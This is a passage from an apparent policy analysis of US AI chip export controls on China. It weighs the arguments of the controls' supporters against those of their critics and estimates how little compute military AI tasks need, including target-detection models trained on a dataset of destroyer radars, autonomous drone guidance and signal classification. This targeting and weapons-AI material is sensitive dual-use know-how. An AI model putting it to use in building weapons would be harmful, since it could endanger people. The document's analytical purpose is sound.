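Some supporters also expect the controls to have more effect over time. In his 2022 CSIS paper, Allen reported that the Biden administration planned to keep the chip threshold constant while chips elsewhere improved. The A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip until late that year, had a TPP just above the threshold of 4,800. The B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000.

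Barath Harithas makes a related argument about training in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. He accepts that China can gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training clusters, which had about 100,000 chips when he wrote. But he expects this to become impossible if a single frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030. A million H100s running for three months would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, thirty times the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule.

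A target of 2035 is hard to reconcile with Estevez's view of how long controls last. He told The Wire China that they are "a time-based tool" and lose their purpose once China can make something as good. To affect the PLA of 2035, they would have to keep Chinese chips well behind into the 2030s, and successive US governments would have to maintain the controls. The Trump administration has already let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which Estevez would have refused.

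Software can also reach military users much faster than a new missile can. CSET found that most of the PLA's AI requests had short timelines, often three to six months. If a Chinese laboratory trains a better model this year, the PLA could be using it next year.

### Slowing and stopping

Supporters generally claim that the controls slow China down rather than stop it. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the US government designed the controls to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress on frontier models. According to the paper, the lag should delay military work on command and control, autonomy and target recognition. Estevez says the aim is to slow the development of AI for military use. Bresnick calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time", and Allen advised the Senate to make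 China's goals "as expensive and complicated as possible".

A good Chinese model does not refute this claim. Critics who treat one as proof that the controls failed are attacking a stronger claim, although supporters have sometimes invited this criticism. Allen, for example, wrote in 2022 that the policy was strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill".

Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, abandoned the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He also said sanctions had forced Russia's army to use chips from dishwashers, which he took as a sign that export controls could degrade an enemy's forces over time. But by 2025 Russia was flying the V2U drone with an Nvidia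 module inside, which weakens his example, at least for small chips.

The weaker claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because any Chinese success might have come sooner without the controls. FDD treats the black market in chips as proof that the controls "bite". High prices on that market show that buyers want more chips than they can get legally, but they do not show that buyers end up with too few for military purposes. A proper test would estimate how long the controls delayed a particular capability and what the PLA could not do in the meantime.

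### What has to be true

For the controls to slow military AI enough to matter, four things have to be true:

1. Some tasks that are important in war fail or get clearly worse without a frontier model or a large number of advanced chips.
2. The delay is long enough to matter, even though more efficient methods, Chinese chips and foreign open-weight models all help China to catch up.
3. The shortage reaches the PLA. Beijing could give its armed forces first call on scarce chips, in which case civilian companies would go short and the PLA would suffer only as far as it depends on their models.
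4. The United States uses the time it gains. Estevez warns that a country that stops advancing while China works around the controls will be "caught flat footed". Bresnick wants US forces to spend the time protecting themselves against AI-enabled surveillance and adopting AI of their own.

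## The case that compute is the wrong thing to limit

Critics attack the compute limits from opposite directions. Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *The LLM Mirage* that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous an AI system is as a weapon. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, mostly objects to the list of forbidden buyers. It wants American companies to sell AI chips to Chinese businesses and refuse only the Chinese military. A government that followed Gupta and Reddie might end up controlling more hardware than the United States does now, while ITIF's approach would mean controlling less.

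### How compute became a measure of danger

Gupta and Reddie use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief that the compute used to build an AI system largely determines how dangerous it is, so that restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. They trace this belief to research unrelated to weapons. Researchers at Baidu in 2017, and at OpenAI in 2020, found that models improve predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Work on the Chinchilla models in 2022 showed how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training text. The claim that large models have "emergent abilities" then raised the fear that a model might suddenly become dangerous above a certain size.

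The amount of compute used to train a model seemed to indicate how advanced it was. In 2020 Ben Buchanan, later a White House adviser on the technology, described AI as a triad of data, algorithms and compute. He argued that compute gave the United States its most durable advantage, because only a few places make advanced chips and governments can restrict their export.

Gupta and Reddie accept that frontier research needs a lot of compute, but they argue that Washington was wrong to infer from this that compute also shows how dangerous a system is as a weapon. Their clearest example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which justified its reporting rules by the risk that AI would help non-experts build biological or nuclear weapons, or help attackers break into computers. But the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it could do either.

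Critics of limiting compute put the choice down largely to convenience. Export control agencies write rules as thresholds and enforce them by licensing shipments, which suits chips better than intentions or military doctrine. This is fair as history, but the critics undervalue convenience. A crude limit that officials can enforce may achieve more than a precise one they can't, as the weakness of the rules on military end users suggests.

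### Errors in both directions

A compute limit misses dangerous systems that need little compute. Gupta and Reddie point to the small networks on Ukraine's drones and to Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to find radars and missile launchers on American destroyers.

Gupta and Reddie think these misses matter because they change the cost of war. If a drone worth a few thousand dollars can reliably destroy something worth millions, the defender loses even when it has the better equipment. The United States is particularly exposed because it has spent so much on aircraft carriers, stealth fighters and missile defences. China therefore only needs AI that is good enough to find and hit expensive targets, even if it doesn't match American frontier models. They consider the most important military AI to be task-specific systems that recognise targets, fuse sensor data, plan trajectories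 and assess damage.

Sensor fusion is on that list, but Bresnick names it as a task that does need advanced compute. The term probably refers to different jobs in the two sources, so the name alone doesn't show how much compute is needed. A small processor can combine a drone's camera image with data from its motion sensors, but combining reports from satellites, ships and aircraft across a whole theatre takes far more computing. Bresnick has the larger job in mind. He describes Chinese strategists who want "information dominance", which means controlling the flow and quality of information while denying it to the enemy.

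The limit also catches harmless systems that use a lot of compute. BIS more or less conceded this in its November 2026 rule on data centres, which exempts software that recommends products to shoppers. Gupta and Reddie add that the burden falls unevenly. Large companies can meet the reporting and security requirements, but small laboratories often cannot, and the AI Diffusion Rule rationed chips to many countries without evidence that they were turning AI into weapons.

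A chip threshold's failure to catch drones weakens the case for the controls if the threshold was supposed to stop drones, or if the PLA could use drones in place of whatever the threshold denies it. But the network that a drone uses to recognise tanks cannot summarise intelligence reports for a general. A limit that does not affect drones may therefore still slow the PLA's decision-support systems, provided that those systems do need the chips.

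Restricting harmless systems is a real drawback of the controls, though supporters would count fewer systems as harmless. If the PLA adopts the models that civilian companies build, as McFaul and Bresnick found it trying to do, a training run paid for by a civilian company could still have military use.

*The LLM Mirage* allows for this reply. Gupta and Reddie "do not claim that compute is irrelevant", only that compute thresholds are an unstable substitute for defining and testing what makes an AI system a weapon. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) combines the two views. It argues that a policy centred on hardware no longer suits AI, because developers can now get more out of a given amount of computing. It still recommends compute thresholds as one of several layers of control, since an adversary would find it harder to get round all of them at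 once.

Gupta and Reddie make a stronger argument when they warn of "misplaced reassurance", meaning that strict limits on large models may leave U.S. officials feeling safe while cheap weapons improve. They don't identify any official who neglected small systems for this reason, and BIS has separate rules on military users, which cover edge processors. But officials have blurred the difference between large models and small systems, as Alan Estevez did when he cited missile seekers to defend the 2022 rule.

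### A limit without a stated target

Gupta and Reddie also argue that a threshold is easy to bargain away if nobody has defined the harm it is meant to prevent. When the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it cited the burden on American companies and the damage to diplomacy but did not discuss which weapons the rule might have hindered. Seven months later, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a share of the revenue.

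Later events fit this account quite well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls, as saying that the H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In November the government was under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

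However, a president who wants a trade deal could just as easily set aside a well-defined rule about drones. A definition would at most force the government to say which military capability it was letting China have. That would be an improvement and is a reason to add a definition to the compute limits, but it does not show that the limits are useless.

### The chips in weapons already in service

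Some Chinese analysts also doubt that the controls affect the chips the PLA uses. When BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, Zhou Chenming, a researcher at the Yuan Wang military science and technology think tank in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that the PLA's active weapons mostly run on 45- and 28-nanometre chips. The PLA therefore "doesn't need" the A100 and H100 for them, he said (*New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately*). The nanometre figures refer to generations of chip manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer. Chipmakers introduced the 45-nanometre generation in about 2007 and the 28-nanometre one in about 2011, while the A100 is a 7-nanometre chip.

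Zhou's claim is plausible because American weapons also use old chips, though outsiders can't easily check it and a Beijing military analyst has reason to play down American sanctions. The South China Morning Post had reported a year earlier that the main processor of the F-35, the newest US stealth fighter, was about as fast as an Intel consumer chip from 2004. Weapons take many years to develop, and their designers care more about stability and resistance to interference than about speed. For processors, the 2022 limits on Chinese chip factories apply only at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, so they don't affect chips this old either.

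Zhou was talking about weapons in service, whose designers chose the chips years ago. Newer weapons that carry their own AI need better chips. The Nvidia Orin module in Russia's V2U drone, for example, uses an 8-nanometre chip. A Chinese factory trying to make a similar chip would be constrained by the American limits on chipmaking tools, even though the finished chip would fall far below the threshold in 3A090.

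He also conceded that the PLA needs supercomputers and large language models, but said that China had developed substitute chips for them, much as Huawei had for its phones. Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubted that China could make such chips cheaply or in large numbers, because its factories seemed to be repurposing older equipment. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that the controls would affect anything in the military that is "computing intensive", such as training or running frontier models. His view is compatible with Zhou's account of the weapons, since a missile can run on a 28-nanometre chip while the headquarters that selects its target uses a language model.

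### Selling to businesses and refusing the army

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* supports keeping advanced AI chips out of China's military systems but calls the ban on sales to the rest of the Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Its argument is mainly economic. Chip companies pay for each new generation with sales of the last, and the American market alone is too small to fund the research. When the US government bars them from China, they lose revenue, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Over time, the United States loses the technological lead that the controls were meant to protect.

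ITIF would keep one kind of control. It would still deny China the most advanced chipmaking equipment, arguing that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Selling China good chips while denying it the means to make them makes sense, because China would stay dependent on American suppliers. ITIF therefore has no objection to slowing China's progress in AI, but it disagrees with the US government about where in the supply chain to do it.

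The evidence that the controls have hurt American chipmakers is mixed. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. But three months later, with the controls nearly three years old, it became the first company to be worth $4 trillion, so it is unlikely to have lacked money for research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patent filings and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation. But CSIS also published *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, which argues that a bill to restrict chip exports further would do more harm than good.

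ITIF's own *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year after a complete break with China in semiconductors, a much more drastic step than the present controls. The estimate is also awkward for ITIF because most of the lost business would go to friendly countries, at least in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion between them, and those in mainland China only $9 billion.

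In the long run, the damage depends on how much faster the controls make China develop its own chips. ITIF describes quick progress at Huawei, which moved production of its Ascend AI chip from Taiwan to mainland China after American restrictions and had an improved version by 2022. ITIF expected a later model to match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. The controls no doubt gave Huawei a bigger market at home. But ITIF quotes the historian Chris Miller's estimate that China has "probably" spent as much on chips as the American CHIPS Act in virtually every year since 2014, long before the controls began. The controls may therefore have sped up a drive for self-sufficiency that was already under way. A ban on chipmaking tools, which ITIF supports, gives China much the same incentive.

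ITIF also wrongly calls the H20 comparable to the H100, although the H20's TPP is far lower. If the two chips were comparable, the case for restricting the H20 would be stronger.

### Competing with Huawei in China

The Trump administration's reasons for selling the H200 resemble ITIF's. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, did not want to sell China the best American chips, but he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the same argument more broadly, telling CNN (2025) that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that the United States should want them to build on American technology. On this view, selling Nvidia chips to Chinese data centres takes sales from Huawei and keeps programmers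 on Nvidia's software.

The plan depended on Beijing's cooperation, which Sacks doubted within days of Trump's announcement. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Beijing later let some companies buy H200s but held back most of the chips. If China admits only as many American chips as it needs to fill the gaps in its own supply, the sales add to its computing power but do little to weaken Huawei. That is roughly what has happened so far, although on a small scale.

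The H200 policy is also an example of refusing chips only to the military. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) January 2026 rule, exporters certify that no military user will get the chips, and a further condition is meant to control the resulting models. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Read strictly, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing such a model for anyone to download. But the rule doesn't mention publication, and this condition doesn't cover companies that don't rent out computing power.

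IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* and CNAS (2026) both express doubt that sellers can keep military users out. The Pentagon named Alibaba a Chinese military company in June 2026 (FDD, 2026), after Washington had approved it as an H200 customer.

### Does the PLA want Nvidia's chips?

Huang told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military won't build on American technology because the United States could cut off the supply at any time, just as the Pentagon wouldn't build on Chinese technology. He also said the Chinese military doesn't need American technology, because China already has plenty of computing capacity, including supercomputers that its own engineers built. If he is right, it would hardly matter whether sellers could identify the Chinese military as a buyer.

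Nvidia repeated both points in January 2026, after a congressional committee accused it of helping DeepSeek improve models that the PLA later used. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* quotes a company statement that China has millions more domestic chips than its armed forces need.

Nvidia has a large commercial interest in persuading people of this. Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year, according to Tech Policy Press's *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*. AsiaOne reports that he lobbied for months before the government eased the H200 rules. He resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

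The point about trust is sensible for weapons. An air force that expects to fly an aircraft for thirty years needs spare parts throughout, and relying on an enemy for them would be reckless. The point applies less to a training cluster, because its owner may replace it after four or five years anyway, and an H100 already installed keeps working after Washington bans the next shipment.

PLA units don't seem to share Huang's caution. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) cites a report that found hundreds of attempts by Chinese military organisations to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Castro, the president of ITIF, thinks the present strategy is failing, so he has no reason to exaggerate the PLA's interest. The chips may not have been delivered, and hundreds of requests over several years may add up to only a few thousand chips. But the requests do show that parts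 of the PLA prefer Nvidia's products to Chinese ones, despite the risk of being cut off.

It is harder to say whether the PLA needs them. Huang may well be right that China has enough computing for its armed forces if Beijing puts them first, since a staff assistant for 10,000 officers might take only about 500 H100s. But the PLA would still depend on models that civilian companies train, and those companies are short of chips and reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, Huang went further and said that the whole country was already well supplied, but in that case Nvidia would struggle to make $50 billion of sales there.

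The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) describes how civilian models can let the military benefit from American chips. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical support and the PLA then procured the resulting model. Nvidia replied that the PLA doesn't depend on American technology, but this doesn't address the benefit the PLA can get indirectly through civilian models.

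### More controls or fewer

The argument that military AI doesn't need expensive chips doesn't justify selling more of them, although people who want to do so sometimes use it. If the danger lies in small models on cheap processors, a government should pay more attention to those processors, but that doesn't show whether selling expensive ones is safe.

Suppose a Chinese distributor orders a thousand Jetson modules, some of which will end up in strike drones. For Gupta and Reddie, this is the kind of sale that matters, and they would set export limits by testing what AI can do on such hardware. If tests found a dangerous capability on mid-range chips, they would want the export thresholds changed immediately, which could bring ordinary commercial processors under control. ITIF would allow the sale unless the seller had reason to suspect a military buyer. It already complains that the controls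 have spread to "less-advanced chips", and a limit low enough to cover a $249 module would restrict far more civilian trade than the present one.

ITIF's argument also supports selling the H200 to Chinese businesses, whereas Gupta and Reddie treat the decision to sell it as a symptom of what is wrong with the policy, because the government weighed industrial advantage without asking which military uses the chips would make possible. They don't say the sale was dangerous. By their own standard, nobody could know that without testing what the PLA can do with a cluster of H200s that it can't do with its existing hardware.

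## Military tasks done by small models

Small military models are probably most often used to find vehicles, ships or people in pictures. The usual tool is an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each thing it recognises and labels it. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker et al., 2024) reports that industry mostly uses the YOLO family of detectors, which are fast and accurate and use little memory. Anyone can download a YOLO network and train it on new pictures.

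### What it takes to train a detector

Ultralytics, the company that maintains YOLOv8, lists a medium-sized version with 25.9 million parameters that uses 78.9 billion FLOP on each image. A standard dataset for training it is COCO, whose 118,000 training photographs show everyday things such as cars, dogs and cups. If a developer runs the network through all the photographs 300 times, the training compute is:

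training FLOP ≈ 3 × FLOP per image × images × passes

3 × (7.89 × 10^10) × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 8 × 10^18

The factor of three covers the forward and backward passes, as it does for a language model.

The result is about one ten-millionth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and about 1/200,000 of the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen3-8B. A good gaming card that sustains 30 trillion operations a second would complete the training run in about three days. Developers rarely get a model right the first time, but even a thousand such runs would take less than 10^22 FLOP. A training-compute threshold low enough to cover this work would also cover many student projects.

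### Radars and missile launchers on destroyers

A military detector has to recognise objects that COCO does not contain. In August 2023 researchers at Berkeley found Zhousidun, the Chinese dataset of naval radars and missile launchers, on a website where developers share training images. Somebody, probably at ShanghaiTech University, had drawn boxes around these components in 608 pictures, mostly of American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. The pictures came from news outlets, military websites and Google Earth.

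Gupta and colleagues trained a larger YOLOv8 network, with 43.7 million parameters, on 557 of the pictures. They made 200 passes through those pictures on ten Nvidia P100s, data-centre chips from 2016. By the same formula, this took about 5.5 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the COCO run. At a quarter of their rated speed, the ten chips could have finished in under an hour.

The researchers scored the model by its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The model scored 0.93 on the 51 pictures they had held back. It scored only 0.45 on computer-generated images of a destroyer on an open sea, viewed from many angles as a drone or satellite might see it. In these images, it found only about a quarter of the radars and launchers, although 87 percent of its detections were correct. It found 18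 percent when the view was from nearly overhead.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that no military was likely to field such a model, but that a small set of real images could turn it into a powerful one. The model lacked realistic training images, and more compute would have helped little, because its scores had stopped improving after about 150 of the 200 training passes.

The experiment supports Gupta and Reddie's point that a dangerous system can need very little compute. Zhousidun is weaker evidence about the PLA, since the dataset's author could have been a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping for a job in the defence industry.

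### Running a detector on a drone or on satellite images

The medium-sized YOLOv8 network needs about 2.4 trillion operations a second to process 30 frames a second. That is less than 2 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, an edge processor well below the US chip threshold. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, but the margin is large enough for weaker modules to run the network too. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports, for example, that Russia's V2U strike drone runs a YOLOv5 network on an Orin module. YOLOv5 networks have between about 2 million and 100 million parameters.

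Satellite images contain far more pixels, but searching a single image still takes little computation. The detector examines squares of 640 by 640 pixels. An area the size of Taiwan, photographed at half a metre per pixel, fills about 350,000 squares, and searching them takes roughly 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP. An H100 running at the speed assumed for training would need just over a minute. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would finish long before the satellite passed over again.

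Small detectors sacrifice some accuracy. Gupta and colleagues note that vision transformers, a newer and heavier kind of network, beat YOLO on the COCO benchmark by at least 17 percent but are harder to train and unsuited to small drones. Small networks have also been improving. Ultralytics' *YOLOv8 vs YOLOv10* lists a medium-sized YOLOv10 that scores slightly higher than its YOLOv8 counterpart with 40 percent fewer parameters and a quarter less computation.

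### Guiding a drone for the last stretch

A drone that loses its radio link close to the target usually misses unless it can fly the last stretch by itself. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a $50 to $100 module for this with a camera and a small computer board, according to CSIS. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, a neural network keeps redrawing its outline, and another algorithm flies the drone.

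Russia's Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that originally cost about $300, has an even simpler system. Bondar explains that its software homes in on a moving object that stands out from the background, without classifying it as a tank or a van. All the mass-produced versions have this software. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone that costs about $50,000.

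Ukrainian officers and manufacturers interviewed by CSIS said that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit could destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These are estimates by people who use or sell the systems, and nobody seems to have run a controlled trial. The gain must also depend on the pilot's skill, since the best pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without it.

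Such drones were still rare when CSIS did its research. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about both armies. The Ukrainian defence ministry has more recently counted over 70 types of AI and computer-vision systems. This suggests that they have spread since, but does not show how many drones carry them.

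Gupta and Reddie cite the CSIS study to support their statement that Ukraine runs models with millions of parameters on Jetson Orin boards "at scale". The study supports the general point, since it describes small models, small datasets and cheap chips, but it gives no parameter counts. It mentions the Jetson Orin only in connection with the Vector, a German reconnaissance drone of which Ukraine had more than 500. Millions of parameters is still a sensible estimate, given the size of public detectors. Gupta and Reddie may have been too cautious about the hardware, because a $50 module must use a cheaper chip than the $249 Orin.

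### Navigating without satellite signals

Both armies jam satellite navigation, so drones need another way to work out where they are. One method is to compare the view from the drone's camera with stored pictures of the ground. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* presumes that the V2U does this, partly because it has only one satellite-navigation module. Ukraine's long-range drones use the same method to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide, often following a planned route of more than 1,000 points.

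Another method, visual odometry, estimates the drone's movement from how the scene shifts between frames. Skydio, an American company, could at first use it only below 30 metres, because the ground had too few distinct features when seen from higher up. The company reached 300 metres with better geometric methods and a large set of its own flight data. Shield AI, also American, combines camera images, motion-sensor readings and any available satellite signals in a statistical estimate of the aircraft's position. In a Ukrainian test, its V-BAT drone withstood seven powerful jammers. The drone later flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery for Ukrainian rockets to strike.

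Much of this work is geometry and statistics and needs few learned parameters. The calculations can run on an onboard computer, and an army that could not buy any data-centre chips could still do them.

Removing the radio link has made some drones much more autonomous. In March 2025, CSIS found no true autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield. A year later, Bondar judged that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U. The first V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered contained mobile-phone modems, but those from October and November 2025 had no means of communication, so nobody could have steered them.

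The evidence for what the V2U does by itself is less clear. Bondar cites a report from May 2025 that seven of the drones left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She treats this as a group decision, but V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. She also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

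### Identifying radio signals and ship noises

An electronic warfare unit can jam or locate a transmitter more easily if it knows what kind of signal it is receiving. In *Over-the-Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2018) trained neural networks to distinguish 24 kinds of modulation, the methods of encoding information in a radio wave. The networks had about 250,000 parameters, a hundredth as many as the medium-sized detector, so a small processor attached to the receiver could run one. The best network was nearly always right when the signal was strong, but its accuracy fell sharply as noise increased.

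A military network that identifies signals faces an enemy who wants to avoid recognition. Armed forces keep some radar and radio settings in reserve for wartime, and a network cannot learn from signals that nobody has recorded.

Sonar classification also uses small networks, typically with no more than a few tens of millions of parameters. Software turns underwater sound into a picture of its frequencies over time, and a network like those used for photographs learns to recognise the patterns. Researchers at China's Northwestern Polytechnical University published a dataset called DeepShip in 2021, with about 47 hours of recordings from 265 civilian ships. Their network correctly sorted roughly 78 percent of the recordings into four ship types, including tankers and tugs. Identifying a quiet submarine is much harder, and navies do not publish their results.

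The best public evidence from a war comes from Ukraine's Zvook system, which listens for drones and missiles with microphones, each connected to a computer the size of a shoebox. A station costs about $500, and the network covers some 20,000 square kilometres. According to CSIS, the system distinguishes helicopters, cruise missiles and several kinds of drone, with a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent. When Russia introduces a new drone, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the model, whereas a navy could need years to collect as many of a new submarine.

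### Learning to fly in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score. A program that controls an aircraft can make its early mistakes in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs trained this way fought simulated battles between F-16s. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights.

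The contest suited the program. It allowed only guns, and the program always had its opponent's exact position. The program also attacked head-on at close range, which safety rules forbid human pilots from doing in training.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 test flights under AI control and flew the first dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the project. The software work and the cost of a modified fighter would discourage a rival air force much more than the price of chips.

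The size of the X-62A's networks is not public, but a racing drone gives some idea of the scale. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their drone, Swift, had beaten three human champions. The network that flew it had two layers of 128 units, or about 21,000 parameters. The researchers trained it in 50 minutes on a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, and the drone carried an older Jetson computer module. Controlling a fighter is harder but similar, because in both cases the network receives a short list of numbers, such as speed and position, and returns control commands.

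| Task | Kind of model | Parameters | Hardware in use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | YOLO detector | About 2 million to 100 million | Jetson Orin module in the V2U | Bondar |
| Last-stage guidance | Image tracker, sometimes with a small neural network | Up to a few million (estimate) | Module costing $50 to $100 | CSIS |
| Navigation without satellites | Image matching and geometry | Few or none | Computer on board the drone | CSIS |
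| Identifying radio signals | Small neural network | About 250,000 | Small processor (estimate) | O'Shea and colleagues |
| Identifying sounds | Neural network reading sound as a picture | Up to tens of millions (estimate) | Shoebox-sized computer | CSIS |
| Flight control | Network trained in simulation | About 21,000 | Older Jetson module | University of Zurich |

### What holds these systems back

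Russia is a good test of whether compute is the main limit on military AI, because it has so little. Bondar reports that its national AI strategy aims to raise the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops, or 7.3 × 10^16 operations a second, to one exaflop by 2030. Computers running at a full 0.073 exaflops would take more than forty years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about two minutes to train the COCO detector. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) also describes Russia as lagging in supercomputers and large language models and concentrating on military uses that need less computing power. Russia's drones depend on foreign chips, many of them American, but these are small commercial chips.

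Data is a more serious limit. Ukraine's defence ministry had too few people to label its drone footage, so it brought in volunteers and private companies and wrote common rules for them. It also keeps a separate set of test images, including tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. The models were publicly available, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), but other countries could not download the footage.

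China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has much less material of this kind. Exercises, satellites and the internet can supply some, but the Zhousidun experiment shows how badly a model can perform when its training images differ from those it has to process in use. Companies with civilian customers may also supply some. Bondar traces the guidance software in Russia's Lancet to a program that its maker also sells for inspecting energy infrastructure and spotting fires, work that produces large amounts of aerial video.

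A bigger model cannot always overcome the limits of sensors. Fog, snow and darkness hide targets from ordinary cameras, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use inflatable tanks and other decoys. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy for a drone to recognise because little else looks like them. But soldiers often travel in civilian vehicles, which a drone would struggle to identify as military unless it saw uniformed troops getting in.

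Chinese experts had similar worries before the export controls. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. These experts were concerned about collecting and managing military data, making high-end sensors, and keeping communications working in a major war. They also thought the PLA's standards and testing were too weak. Many doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat, partly because the systems might attack civilians or friendly forces.

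The main obstacles that Bresnick reports do not include a shortage of chips. But this tells us little about the effect of the controls, because the United States announced them only in October 2022 and nearly all the articles must have been written earlier. The articles also discussed an older kind of AI. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI-related contracts that the PLA and Chinese defence companies had awarded in 2020, and found that they were buying systems for intelligence analysis, maintenance, information warfare, navigation and target recognition. Large language models had barely reached military procurement at the time.

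How much testing a system needs depends partly on how many mistakes a government will accept. Bondar says that Russia has continued to use and modify the V2U despite civilian casualties. A military that worries more about hitting its own troops, as these Chinese authors did, has to test longer.

A promising design also has to reach production to become a working weapon. The Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised AI-controlled groups of drones since 2021, but neither public sources nor the Ukrainian military personnel interviewed by CSIS confirm that it has fielded any. By August 2025, industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Volunteers first built the Molniya drone in their garages, and the Russian government paid for mass production after it proved effective at the front.

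### Whether small models depend on large ones

Supporters of the controls could reply that building a small model requires large ones. A large model can label the small model's training pictures, generate artificial ones, or produce outputs that the small model learns to copy, a method called distillation. If small models depend on this help, a limit on large models would eventually affect small ones too.

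Large models can save labour. In 2022, no product on the market could classify Russian equipment in drone footage, so Ukraine needed people to label it. Today, a general vision model could draw many of the outlines, and people could check them. Meta's Segment Anything, for example, outlines objects in images, and the Chinese military can already download it because its weights are open. Meta said in 2023 that training it took 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips 68 hours. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about one five-thousandth of 10^26. Losing access to better models would make labelling slower and more expensive, but Ukraine has shown that people can do the work.

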